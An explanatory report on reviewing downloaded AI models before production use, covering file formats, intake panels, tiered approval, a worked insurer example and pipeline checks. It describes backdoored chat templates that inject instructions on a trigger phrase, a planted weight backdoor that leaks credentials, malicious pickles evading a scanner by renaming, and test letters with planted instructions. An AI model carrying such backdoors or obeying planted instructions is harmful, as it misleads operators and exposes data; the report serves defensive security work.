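# Security review of downloaded AI models before production deployment

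## What comes with a downloaded model, and where it can be reviewed

An organisation can download a finished AI model from a model hub, a public website where anyone can publish models, and run it on its own machines instead of building a model or renting access to one. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest hub, Hugging Face, held about 2.1 million models in January 2026. In a security review, the organisation decides whether such a model may run on its systems, in which version and with what access. Much of this resembles the review of any outside software, but a model consists mostly of numbers, often billions of them, which no reviewer can read the way a programmer reads code.

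### What a repository contains

A downloaded model arrives as a repository, a folder of files with a version history. Most of its size is the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which determine its behaviour. A configuration file gives the model's dimensions and names its architecture, the design that fixes how the weights combine. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer tampering among the supply-chain risks, because a changed tokenizer can break up dangerous strings differently. The survey also warns about adapters, small add-on sets of weights that change a model's behaviour without altering the original weights.

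Conversational models also need a chat template. A language model only continues text and has no built-in way to tell speakers apart, so a script turns the list of messages into the exact text the model reads. These scripts are programs, usually written in Jinja2, a language with loops and conditions. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights*, a May 2026 post from the makers of a library for running models locally, puts the template of Google's Gemma 4 at about 250 lines. An application has to rerun the template every time someone adds a message.

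Some repositories also contain Python code. Standard loading libraries support common architectures, but an author who invents a new one has to include the code that defines it. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total. Their worked example is a prominent model, DeepSeek-R1, whose repository supplies its own configuration script.

These files do nothing until other software reads them. A loader builds the model in memory, and a server passes requests to it and returns the answers. Programs such as Transformers, vLLM and llama.cpp do this work. They are obtained separately from the model and have their own versions and bugs. Machines Against Humanity's *A (Security) Primer for Open Source AI* therefore calls a repository a "trust bundle" and argues that trust decisions should cover the exact revision of every component, together with the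 loader and runtime that interpret it. This is a sound scope for a review, because approving only the weights file would leave out most of the places where an attacker could work.

### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

Much of the risk depends on the format of the weights file. Pickle is Python's general-purpose format for saving objects, and PyTorch, the most common framework for building models, long made it the default. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python runs to rebuild the saved object, as Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the sensitive instructions into three kinds: those that import a function or class, those that invoke it, and those that alter an existing object. Ordinary model files need these instructions, for example to import the function that rebuilds a table of numbers and call it on the stored data.

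However, the pickle format does not limit files to harmless functions. A pickle can import a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it when the file is opened, with all the privileges of the person or service that opened it. In Hugging Face's demonstration, a doctored pickle runs its extra instruction and then returns the expected data, so the fact that a model loads and works normally is little evidence that its file is safe.

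A static scan inspects a file without loading or running it, so it can safely list a pickle's instructions. Qin and colleagues describe loading as three stages: the framework finds the pickle data, which may be inside an archive; Python interprets the data; and the resulting objects form the model. A scanner that searches the archive differently from the framework may miss the part that will run, which is one of several reasons scanners make mistakes. Pickle is still common enough for this to matter, since 9.3% of the popular recent repositories in Qin and colleagues' sample relied on it.

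Hugging Face's replacement is safetensors. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, a file consists of a JSON (structured text) header followed by raw numbers, and contains nothing to execute. The format caps the header at 100 MB so that a malformed file cannot exhaust a machine's memory. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an outside audit found no critical flaw leading to code execution, though it did find imprecisions in the specification. Safetensors covers only the weights. The configuration, tokenizer, template and any Python code come as separate files, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that weights-only formats merely shift the trust problem to the architecture code. This matters most for novel designs, because the code for a common architecture is already in a library the organisation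 runs.

GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary hardware. Under the specification, Debian's *gguf.md*, a single file is meant to hold everything needed to load a model, with a series of labelled values, known as metadata, followed by the weights. Models that accept images still tend to need a second file. Qin and colleagues class GGUF with safetensors as a data-based format, which is correct for the weights. But the metadata usually includes the chat template, which is a program that acts on the text the model reads.

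GGUF files also tend to come from someone other than the model's maker. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) points out that laboratories generally release full-precision weights, and volunteers then produce the smaller, less precise copies that people deploy. A well-known name in a file's title is therefore weak evidence of who last edited the file. In April 2026, Hugging Face held more than 1.8 million GGUF files in roughly 180,000 repositories.

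### Five ways a download can do harm

A model file in pickle format can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, joint guidance of March 2026 from the cyber agencies of eight countries, warns that an attacker can also put malicious code into a post-install script or a preprocessing step. In any of these places, the code can read files, steal credentials or open a connection to the attacker.

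A repository can also do harm through its Python code, even if its weights are safe and it contains no pickle files. When the user turns on a setting, called `trust_remote_code` in the Transformers library, the loader downloads the repository's Python files and runs them with the user's privileges. Siddiq and colleagues ran four common scanning tools, including PickleScan and ModelScan, on the repositories they had collected. The tools reported nothing in the Python code that would run at loading, since they mainly examine serialised model files. An attacker who hijacks a respected publisher's account can also replace harmless code with malicious code. This is the main argument for pinning, which means naming one exact version instead of using the newest.

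An attacker can hide instructions in a model's chat template without changing the weights or compromising the host machine. Fogel and colleagues altered templates to insert extra instructions ahead of the operator's own whenever a user's message contained a chosen phrase. Across eighteen models, factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average when the phrase appeared, with no measurable change when it did not. They uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face, whose scans did not flag them, and later removed them. Because templates are readable text, a reviewer can compare the downloaded template line by line with the one in the original publisher's repository. Fogel and colleagues argue that this would raise many false alarms, because organisations often customise templates for good reasons. That is less of a problem on the day of download, before the organisation has made its own changes.

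Reviewers can't find altered behaviour in the weights by comparing text. Someone may have trained the model to perform worse in general, to be biased on one subject, or to carry a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. These changes can be present even if the safetensors file is flawless and the loader is fully up to date. Only the model's answers, or analysis of the weights themselves, could reveal them.

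Flaws in loading software can make a file that contains no code as dangerous as one that does. NVD's *CVE-2026-27940*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a miscalculated size in llama.cpp's GGUF reader that allowed a crafted file to overwrite memory. The developers had fixed a similar bug in the same source file before but missed some places. *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in the Transformers library that let a repository's configuration file override the user's refusal to run remote code for one type of model. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2026) describes a comparable 2025 failure in Keras, another framework, where a crafted file in its supposedly safe format could execute code even with safe mode on. Data-only formats are still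 useful because developers can patch such bugs, whereas running code is part of how pickle works.

The five harms begin at different moments, and the moment determines which checks come in time.

| Harm | Where it sits | Earliest moment it can strike |
|---|---|---|
| Code that runs on loading | Pickle files, install and preprocessing scripts | The first time anyone opens the file or runs the script, even on a test machine |
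| Code the loader fetches | Python files in the repository | The first load with remote code allowed |
| Flaws in the loading software | The organisation's own loader or server | The moment the flawed program reads a crafted file |
| Hidden instructions in a template | Chat template, including inside GGUF | The first request, test or real, that meets the template's condition |
| Altered behaviour in the weights | The weights or an adapter | The first request, or the first one containing the trigger |

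An attack on the host machine may not start when the model is first loaded. Digregorio and colleagues divide a model's life into loading, inference (answering requests) and training, and cite recent attacks that don't start until inference. A first load with no suspicious activity is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the model is safe.

### From request to live traffic

Suppose a team wants a local model for sorting customer letters. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the platform scans every file for malware at each change, so one check has taken place before anyone in the organisation acts. The team's request can then go through an intake gate, a decision point that a model must pass before the organisation may use it. The organisation has not downloaded any files yet, so the questions at this gate are about the publisher, licence, format and version. The University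 of Oxford's staff checklist, *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, advises treating a vague model card (the repository's description page) as a warning sign and recording the exact revision.

After approval, the files go into quarantine, an isolated store where they stay until someone has checked them. The eight agencies recommend quarantine for outside data and ask organisations to validate models when they retrieve them. Isolating a model until it has been validated is a natural extension of that advice. In quarantine, a reviewer compares each file's digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes, with the publisher's. A match shows that nobody altered the file on the way, though the publisher's own copy may have been unsafe. Static scans, the template comparison and a reading of any Python code also belong at this stage.

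Reviewers first load the model during testing. The Oxford checklist calls for a disposable, isolated environment without production credentials, sensitive data or access to internal systems. Reviewers can monitor the machine as the model loads, for example to see which files it opens and whether it attempts to connect to the network. They then ask the model a fixed set of questions, including hostile ones, and keep the answers as evidence.

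A model that passes review enters the model registry, the organisation's internal store and record of approved versions. A useful entry includes the model's digest, a named owner, the approved use and a review date. It can also include an AI bill of materials, which lists the model's components, such as its base model, data sources, software and licences.

From there the deployment pipeline, the automated sequence of steps that builds, tests and releases software, combines the model with its server and supporting libraries. The pipeline can repeat the earlier scans and extend them to the server and libraries. The production cluster, the group of machines that runs live services, can apply admission control and refuse to start anything that breaks a stated rule, such as a model whose digest is missing from the registry. If the cluster accepts the model, the server loads it again and begins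 answering real requests. The remaining checks apply to the running system and include logs that the model cannot alter, limits on its network access, alerts, and a prepared way to restore the previous version.

### Review before and after serving traffic

Review before serving traffic covers every check that finishes before the model answers its first real request, from the questions at the intake gate to admission control. Review after the model starts serving traffic covers what the organisation can learn only later: the requests real users send, the model's answers, the connections the server opens, and newly disclosed flaws in software that looked sound when it was approved.

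A downloaded model can be dangerous before it receives any traffic. OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr*, an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, describes a flaw in the vLLM server that let a repository's code run during loading, "before any request handling", even when the operator had switched remote code off. An attacker could have fully compromised a company's machine before it served a single user, and that machine might well have been the one used for testing. Static scans therefore have to come before the first load, and the first load has to take place in an environment the organisation can accept losing.

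Most organisations check models at several of these points, but opinions differ on which checks to rely on. Advocates of central review want every model to pass a single intake review before it enters the organisation. Those who favour the deployment pipeline put more trust in automatic checks, because these run on every release even if nobody requests a review. Others take a stricter approach and would allow only safe file formats and known publishers, to keep the most dangerous files out. Advocates of containment expect some harmful models to get through, so they focus mainly on limiting and monitoring what a model can do once it serves users.

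## The case for a central review before a model enters the organisation

Advocates of central review point out that free models don't go through the checks an organisation makes when it buys software. For a purchase, someone has to request the money, the purchasing department looks into the supplier, lawyers read the contract, and the security team often sends the supplier questions. These steps are slow and seldom uncover malicious code, but they make the organisation decide at a known moment to adopt the product and name someone responsible for it. An engineer can download a free model in minutes without asking anybody, and the security team may not hear of it until something goes wrong.

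The engineer also gets no contract in which a supplier accepts part of the risk. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a law firm's briefing on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), compares them with hosted AI services, many of which come with an indemnity, a promise to cover some of the customer's losses. An organisation that runs a downloaded model may have no such promise if the model reproduces copyrighted text or gives inaccurate or discriminatory answers. It also takes over work the provider would have done, such as controlling access, fixing vulnerabilities and meeting breach-notification rules. If no outside company has accepted these risks, someone in the organisation should knowingly accept them, and an engineer in a hurry usually lacks the authority to do so.

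A model's licence imposes terms, mostly on the user. Cooley's lawyers find that publishers increasingly write their own licences for open-weight models. Some of these licences limit commercial use or the volume of use, and some forbid using the model's outputs to improve a competing model. Terms that suit an internal tool may not suit a product sold to customers. A file scanner can't determine whether the terms are suitable, because that depends on how the organisation intends to use the model.

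Another reason to review models on entry is that a check in the deployment pipeline runs only when somebody tries to release one. By then an engineer has probably opened the file on a laptop or a test machine, and opening a malicious pickle file is enough to run the attacker's code.

Open-source libraries are also free, and few organisations send every one of them to a committee, which weakens the comparison with purchasing. But a typical application depends on hundreds of libraries and perhaps one or two models, so reviewing each model by hand is at least feasible. Libraries also tend to come under a handful of standard licences that lawyers already know.

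### What agencies, a university and two suppliers advise

The broadest official advice is the joint guidance from the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it in October 2025, and the current version dates from 5 March 2026. The agencies recommend quarantining outside data on dedicated, isolated systems and running automated tests for malicious content and deliberate corruption. They advise moving the data to internal systems only after verifying "a base level of security".

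The agencies recommend keeping a registry of model versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. Each new version should go through the same steps before anyone uses it, and testing should continue at intervals afterwards. The agencies advise choosing reputable publishers but treating everything from the web as untrusted. They also warn that it can be hard to verify how well security tools work.

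The registry is the closest the agencies come to endorsing a central review, since somebody has to decide what goes into it. They don't specify who, so it could be a panel of four departments or one engineer with a good script. They also let each organisation set its priorities through its own risk assessment. Their guidance therefore supports a required decision and a shared record, but the case for a panel needs other support.

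The University of Oxford puts more weight on accountability. Its checklist ends with three questions, and a "no" to any of them pauses the approval:

1. Can staff trace where the model came from and what data went into its training? If not, they should not proceed.
2. Has the model behaved acceptably in tests that reflect real use, including hostile ones? If not, it goes back for structured testing.
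3. Does the record show a named owner, a documented version and a review date? If not, staff return to the step that sets up approval and monitoring.

The first question is the hardest to satisfy, because further work by the applicant may not change the answer. Cooley's lawyers note that the origin of training data is not always transparent, so a strict reviewer could reject many reputable models. The eight agencies set a more attainable standard, telling organisations to look for openness about the categories and sources of training data and about known limitations. An organisation that adopts Oxford's question should write down how much disclosure counts as a "yes", because otherwise the answer will depend on which reviewer handles the request.

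In October 2026, *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a white paper by Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA. The white paper starts from the same point that Cooley's lawyers reached from the legal side. The two companies warn that organisations running open-weight models may have to supply controls that a hosting provider would otherwise handle, according to *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (Markovic, 2026). The white paper sorts the dangers into 30 types under five headings: cybersecurity, data protection, content, interaction between people and AI, and bias.

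Markovic's most useful advice is to "establish provenance before behavior". Reviewers should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that they have the file the publisher released, and only then test how the model behaves. Fine-tuning a model (training it further), merging it with another or compressing it can weaken its built-in protections without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks, so a team that tests only those tasks would miss the change. Markovic also describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a small open model, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When the trigger appeared inside a coding tool, the model leaked the project's credentials.

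Many publishers don't sign their models. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk, which is more practical than refusing the model. A valid signature identifies the signer but, like a matching digest, can't show that the original was safe. Both companies have a commercial interest in the wide use of open weights. Microsoft has argued publicly against prohibiting them, while conceding that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". Still, their advice on checking integrity agrees with that of the eight government agencies, which don't have that commercial interest.

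American organisations that want a formal list of controls will have to wait. The US standards institute NIST is still adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (COSIS), though many documents still use its earlier name, Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST renamed it on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", but its subject is the same. NIST released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline on predictive AI in January 2026. It lists no public draft for any of the five planned use cases, including the one on adapting and using large language models, so a supplier who claims compliance with these overlays can have followed an outline at most.

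### From request to decision

None of these bodies sets out a complete intake procedure, but their advice supplies most of the parts. The person who wants the model files the request, and the manager whose work it will serve signs it as business owner. A good request fits on two pages and states:

- the exact repository and revision, the publisher, and the base model from which this one descends;
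- the file formats, and whether the model needs Python code from its repository;
- the licence and the intended use;
- the data the model will receive, and where its answers will go;
- the network access, credentials and tools it needs;
- the harm a wrong answer could do, and who would notice it.

The form should include the base model as well as the publisher, because the publisher may have built on another company's work. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a Cisco study, cites public documentation showing that some of NVIDIA's Nemotron releases build on weights from Alibaba's Qwen models. A request that named only NVIDIA would leave out Alibaba. Cooley's lawyers recommend checking the ownership and jurisdiction of such upstream contributors, and whether trade restrictions apply to them. They treat foreign origin as a matter for ordinary diligence, not a bar to adoption.

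Four reviewers then assess different aspects of the request. The security reviewer examines the files, the software that will load them and the access the model needs, and searches for previously reported problems. For this search, Oxford recommends the AI Incident Database, public vulnerability records and the repository's discussion pages. It warns staff not to take a high download count as evidence of safety.

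The legal reviewer checks the licence against the intended use and notes which risks no supplier has accepted. In Europe this reviewer may have less documentation to work from. Cooley's lawyers note that the EU's AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from certain duties to document their models and inform the companies that build on them.

A data protection reviewer asks what personal information will reach the model, how long it will stay in the logs and who can read them. Finally, the business owner decides whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk. Security staff can describe that risk but are poorly placed to accept it for a department whose work they don't do. The white paper's headings support this division, since a security team has no special skill in judging bias or whether employees will trust a model's answers too readily. The business owner should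 bring in somebody who knows the work well enough to notice when a plausible answer is wrong.

The panel first decides, from documents alone, whether to allow the download into quarantine. It then decides whether to allow the model's use, based on evidence that reviewers gather in quarantine and testing: matching digests, scan results, a record of the model's first load, and the saved test questions with their answers. The file should also hold an AI bill of materials, if one exists, and a dated copy of the licence, because the publisher may later change the terms. Every item should refer to the same digest, or the panel could approve one version based on tests of another.

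At the second decision, the panel can approve the model for the stated use, approve it with conditions, allow further testing only, ask for missing evidence, or refuse. It can also redirect the team to a model it has already approved or to a hosted service with a contract. Cooley's lawyers suggest comparing hosted services with self-hosting before deployment. An approval should cover one version of the model and one use. A refusal needs written reasons that other teams can read, so that they don't request the same model again.

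Exceptions need stricter handling than approvals because temporary permission tends to become permanent. Oxford asks staff to document their reason for using a riskier file format, but that reason may later stop applying. An exception should therefore also have an owner, an end date, and a measure that reduces the risk until then. For example, the panel might let a team use a pickle file for 60 days on an isolated machine while the team converts the weights to safetensors. The permission then lapses unless the owner brings new evidence.

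If the model already serves customers, the sudden expiry of an exception could do more damage than the exception itself, so the owner should get a warning some weeks ahead and have a replacement or an older version ready. The panel can record the end date in the model registry so that automated checks in the deployment pipeline can enforce it.

### How much review each use needs

Requiring a full panel for every experiment would be wasteful and would lead engineers to avoid the process. NVIDIA already varies the depth of approval for the models it builds itself. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which an independent committee must approve models in the highest risk category, and a business unit leader approves those in the next one down. The same principle works for models from outside. The following scheme is an illustration, and each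 organisation would set its own deadlines.

| Use | Who decides | Evidence | Answer due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated experiment with public or invented data | An automatic rule, or one security reviewer if the rule does not fit | Identified publisher, exact revision, clean scan, disposable machine | Same day |
| Internal tool without sensitive data | Security reviewer and business owner | The above, plus a licence check and a short structured test | 3 working days |
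| Internal tool with personal or confidential data | All four reviewers | The above, plus a monitored first load, hostile tests, a data protection assessment and a rollback plan | 10 working days |
| Customer-facing service, or a model that can act on other systems | All four reviewers and a senior executive | The above, plus tests by people outside the project and an incident plan | 20 working days |

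The tier depends on how the model is used, so the same weights can fall in the first row for one team and the last row for another. Size and reputation are poor guides to the tier. A small model that can issue refunds may do more damage than a very large one that suggests titles for internal newsletters.

Even the lowest tier includes a scan and a disposable machine, because a file that runs code when opened will do so in an experiment as well as in a live service. The weak point of any such scheme is that teams classify themselves. A team under pressure may wrongly call its project an experiment, and a real experiment may gradually come into daily use. The best safeguard is to enforce the lowest tier's limits technically. If the experimental machine can't reach real data or other systems, the model will be of little use there to a team that has understated its plans, and the team will have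 to return for another review.

### An insurer's claims letters

Suppose an insurer receives 3,000 letters a week about claims, and staff sort them by hand into new claims, further evidence, complaints, letters from lawyers and general correspondence. An engineer proposes sorting them with a model that has nine billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At two bytes each, the parameters take up about 18 GB, so the model fits on one server and the letters don't have to leave the company. The case and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the advice above.

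The head of claims operations signs the request as business owner. The request falls into the third tier because the letters contain medical and bank details. The engineer has asked for a version that a volunteer fine-tuned on insurance letters and published as a GGUF file. The volunteer's account is four months old, and the model card doesn't describe the letters used for fine-tuning. The panel answers "no" to Oxford's first question and refuses the download. It suggests the base model, which an established laboratory publishes in safetensors format. The base model's licence permits commercial use, and its model card lists the main categories of training data. The engineer amends the request, and the panel allows the download into quarantine on the third working day.

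The files' digests match the publisher's, and the scans find nothing. The repository contains no Python code, and a reviewer reads the chat template and finds only formatting instructions. The laboratory does not sign its releases, so the security reviewer follows the white paper and records the model's integrity as an open risk. Loading the model on an isolated test machine triggers no attempt to open a network connection.

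The team then tests the model on 1,000 old letters that two claims handlers have already sorted, with names and account numbers removed. The model puts 94% of them in the right category, but the claims handlers point out that some of its errors are more serious than others. It files 9 of the 80 complaints as general correspondence, where a letter can wait for weeks, even though the insurer has to answer complaints by a deadline.

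The letters also come from strangers, some of whom have a reason to influence the outcome. The engineer therefore writes 50 letters that contain instructions to the model, such as a request to treat the claim as urgent. Six of them change the category.

On the ninth working day, the panel grants a conditional approval for six months. The model may only choose a category from the fixed list, so it can't reply to a customer or affect a payment. Any other output sends the letter to a person. For the first three months, staff will also read every letter that the model files as general correspondence. The server gets no outbound network access, and the logs expire after 30 days. The approval covers one digest, and fine-tuning the model or using it to summarise letters would need a new request. The missing signature stays an open risk until the approval expires, when the security reviewer will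 check whether the laboratory has begun to sign its models. Until the first review, the insurer keeps enough trained staff to go back to sorting by hand.

The most valuable findings in this case came from asking who had fine-tuned the first model and which mistakes would matter most. A file scanner would not have revealed either. The panel would probably have missed a well-made backdoor in the laboratory's own weights, but it restricted the model to five possible answers on a machine with no outbound network access, which limited the damage a backdoor could do.

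### Delay, and staff who go round the gate

The main objection to central review is that committees slow everything down without making it safer, and that impatient staff then avoid them. Research on ordinary software provides good evidence for the claim about delay without added safety. DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery, studied approval by managers or boards outside the team making the change. *Streamlining change approval* reports that such approval slowed delivery, and that there was no evidence that more formal processes were associated with fewer failed changes. Delay can also add risk, because teams waiting for permission save up their changes and release them in larger batches, where a failure does more harm. DORA's report (2019) recommended review by colleagues during development, backed by automated tests.

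Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, from the same school of researchers, had reached similar conclusions in their 2018 book *Accelerate*, using survey data from 2014 to 2017. According to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, they found that external approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not correlated with the share of changes that failed. A longer extract from the book in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* includes their conclusion that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all". Kosli, which sells software for recording changes, calls change advisory boards "risk theatre".

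None of this research concerned downloaded models, and only part of it applies to them. The researchers counted changes that broke a service, but didn't measure whether a board kept out a hostile file or an unsuitable licence. The changes were mostly frequent edits by an organisation's own programmers, whose colleagues could read the code and judge it better than a board outside their team could. No colleague can read nine billion weights that way, so peer review, the recommended alternative, is weaker for weights than for code. The correlations may also have another explanation. According to Octopus Deploy's article, organisations sometimes set up boards after a series of failed releases. If so, boards would be more common where systems were already unstable, which could hide any benefit they brought.

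The finding about delay applies much better here, since a three-week wait for approval delays any release by three weeks. A slow review could also keep an organisation on an old model version after the publisher had fixed a fault.

Many surveys address the second half of the objection, but they are less informative than their headline figures suggest. ChannelBuzz.ca's *68% of security leaders admit to unauthorized AI usage* (2025) reports a study by UpGuard, a risk-management company, in which eight in ten employees used unapproved AI tools. Lenovo's survey of 6,000 employees at large organisations found a far lower figure, between one-fifth and one-third of workers, according to Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training*. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* reports that Lenovo surveyed people in twelve countries in December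 2025 and January 2026.

Much of the gap between 80% and at most a third probably comes from how each company defined unapproved use. More importantly, these surveys cover AI tools at work in general, and much of the use they count is of consumer services such as chatbots. Running a downloaded model takes some technical knowledge and usually a suitable machine, while anyone can open a chatbot in a browser. The surveys therefore show that many employees will ignore an AI rule that gets in their way, but not how many engineers run unreviewed models or whether a central review makes that more common. Still, 68% of the security leaders in UpGuard's study admitted to unauthorised use themselves, which matters because such people would help to run the review.

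The surveys also offer some evidence of why people bypass the rules. BlackFog (2026), a security vendor, surveyed 2,000 people. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports that 60% of them would accept security risks to work faster or meet a deadline, and that 63% thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if no approved option existed. The second figure is encouraging for advocates of central review, because an organisation can provide an approved option.

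Supporters of central review answer the objection with tiers, deadlines and a catalogue of approved models. DORA's own advice supports the tiers, since its researchers list treating all changes equally as a common mistake and recommend extra scrutiny for high-risk ones. They also see a continuing role for boards in business decisions that trade speed against risk. Putting an unsigned model in front of customers is such a decision. DORA also found that teams perform better when they understand the approval process, even if the process stays the same, so a published form and a clear description of the tiers are easy improvements.

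Deadlines for the panel only help if missing one has a consequence. Automatic approval would be dangerous for a model that handles personal data, because an overworked panel would let through requests it had not read. It is safer to send a late request to a named executive, who must decide it or explain the delay to the business owner. For the lowest tier, where the machine is disposable and holds no real data, an automatic rule can answer most requests at once.

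A catalogue saves the most time. If the insurer's marketing department later wants a model for sorting survey replies, it can start with the version that the claims department uses. Reviewers do not have to examine the files, licence and publisher again, and can concentrate on the new use. The catalogue has to be the organisation's own. Defense One (2026) reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the company's cloud catalogue at over 11,000 models, and nobody could have reviewed all of those for one insurer's purposes. Microsoft scans some of them, but according to VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware*, it also tells customers that no scan detects every malicious action and that they must decide for themselves whom to trust.

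The approved models also have to be good enough to use. *Lurking in the shadows*, in the Journal of Accountancy, describes a survey in which 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs. A panel that approves three models and then stops reviewing new ones would soon have the same problem, especially as new models appear every few weeks. Somebody should therefore be responsible for the catalogue, retiring old entries and reviewing promising new models before anyone asks for them.

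An organisation can check whether this reply applies to it. DORA recommends measuring how long changes wait for outside approval, and the same wait is easy to measure for models. The security team can also search servers and laptops for model files missing from the registry, and give the people using them a period to register them without penalty. If waits are short and the searches still find many unregistered models, delay is not the main reason people avoid the review, and faster reviews alone won't get them to submit their models.

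## The case for automatic checks inside the deployment pipeline

A review panel's refusal does not by itself prevent deployment, because the server that will run the model isn't connected to the panel's records and loads whatever files its settings specify. Supporters of automatic checks therefore want the deployment pipeline to enforce the decision. The pipeline would stop a release if the model's files lacked an approval or failed a test, regardless of who requested the release or how urgent it was.

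Public warnings don't stop people from using risky models. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged. They found 3,757, or 22%, in at least one project. They also looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and found none in which the code verified where the model came from or made it safer to load. A flag doesn't prove that a model is malicious, since many flags concern a risky file format. The projects were public, and many probably had no security team. The study is therefore weak evidence of how well staff obey an internal panel, but it does show that people use flagged models when no step in the release process checks for warnings.

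Automatic checks can also run far more often than a panel can meet. The panel reviews a model once and then perhaps every six months. Between reviews, a team may adopt a corrected tokenizer, an edited chat template or a new adapter, and each change produces a slightly different model. A pipeline can run the same tests on every version, including urgent fixes made outside working hours.

Few supporters of automatic checks would remove people from the decision entirely. In its cloud security benchmark, Microsoft rates using only approved models as a "must have". It recommends automated scanning and a policy that blocks unapproved deployments, but also a review by the security team and sign-off by the business owner. The pipeline then checks for human approval as one of its conditions.

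Most published workflows for scanning models come from companies that sell scanners or related software. These workflows are useful guides to the order of steps and the available settings, but a vendor's claims about how much its own product catches are weak evidence.

### Fetching the exact files

The pipeline starts with a request for an exact version of a model. Hugging Face repositories use Git, which records each change as a commit with a long identifier. People often refer to a version by a tag instead, which is a label such as "v2", but anyone with write access can normally move a tag to another commit. According to Microsoft (2026), attackers did this in March 2026 to a component of Trivy, a widely used open-source security scanner, moving 76 of its 77 version tags to malicious code. Pipelines that named the component by one of those tags ran that code the next time they started.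 A request for a model should therefore give the full commit identifier.

An internal proxy, a server between the organisation's machines and the hub, then downloads the files and quarantines them. *Securely Introducing Open Source Models into Your Organization* (Pearcy, 2025), a post for the scanner vendor HiddenLayer, suggests blocking direct access to Hugging Face so that staff have to use the request form. All later steps should use the proxy's copy, because if each step downloaded the model again, the pipeline could test one set of files and release another.

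Next, the pipeline computes a digest for each file and puts them in a list called a manifest. The digest of the manifest identifies the whole model. When the publisher lists its own digests, the pipeline compares the two sets and stops if they differ.

The pipeline also has to list the type of every file, which it should determine from the file's contents, not its name. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* describes uploading the same malicious pickle to Hugging Face under several names. The hub's pickle scanner flagged the file when its name ended in `.pkl` or `.pt`, but labelled it "not a pickle" when the name ended in `.json` or `.keras`.

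*Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, from Cloudsmith, which sells such a proxy, includes a sample rule that blocks a list of risky file extensions. A pickle renamed to end in `.json` would get past this rule. It is safer to allow only listed file types, look inside archives, and hold everything else. The pipeline should also note any Python files and chat templates at this point, because a person may need to read them.

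### Scanning, loading and testing

The static scan should run as a separate job on a machine that holds no credentials. A scanner reads files that may be malicious, and it is third-party software that an attacker could take over. The malicious version of Trivy searched the machine for cloud keys and other secrets, sent them to the attackers, and then ran the normal scan. The job finished with the expected output, so its operators had no reason to suspect anything. Trivy mainly looks for known flaws in software, but a hijacked model scanner could steal secrets in the same way.

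A scan job only needs to read the quarantined files and record a result. It doesn't need cloud keys, registry access or a network connection, and without them a hijacked scanner would have little to steal and no easy way to send it out. Microsoft also advises using a clean machine for each job and pinning outside components to a commit. This advice is easy to overlook. For example, the sample workflows in Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration*, the documentation for the ModelAudit scanner, refer to outside components by tag and install the newest version of the scanner. A pinned scanner may stop receiving new detection rules, so somebody has to test and adopt updates on a schedule.

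After the scan, the pipeline loads the model in a sandbox, a disposable test machine with no network access. The sandbox should use the same version of the loading software as the live service, since a malicious file may exploit a flaw in one version and fail in another. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, suggest watching for attempts to reach the network, start other programs or write files in unexpected places. Cutting off the network also exposes a repository that fetches more code while loading, because the load will usually fail.

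Tan and colleagues treat test-loading the model in a sandbox as optional because a robust sandbox takes a lot of engineering. Their proposal is a position paper with no results yet. The work is easy to justify for a model that will handle confidential data, because a test load can show what some suspicious instructions do, while a static scan can only recognise them.

The pipeline then runs behaviour tests and compares the scores with thresholds. The team should set the thresholds before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to choose ones the model already meets. One overall score is rarely enough. The insurer in the earlier example could require each new version to do at least as well as the first on overall accuracy, misfiled complaints and letters with planted instructions. A version that raised overall accuracy from 94% to 96% but misfiled 15 complaints instead of 9 would fail.

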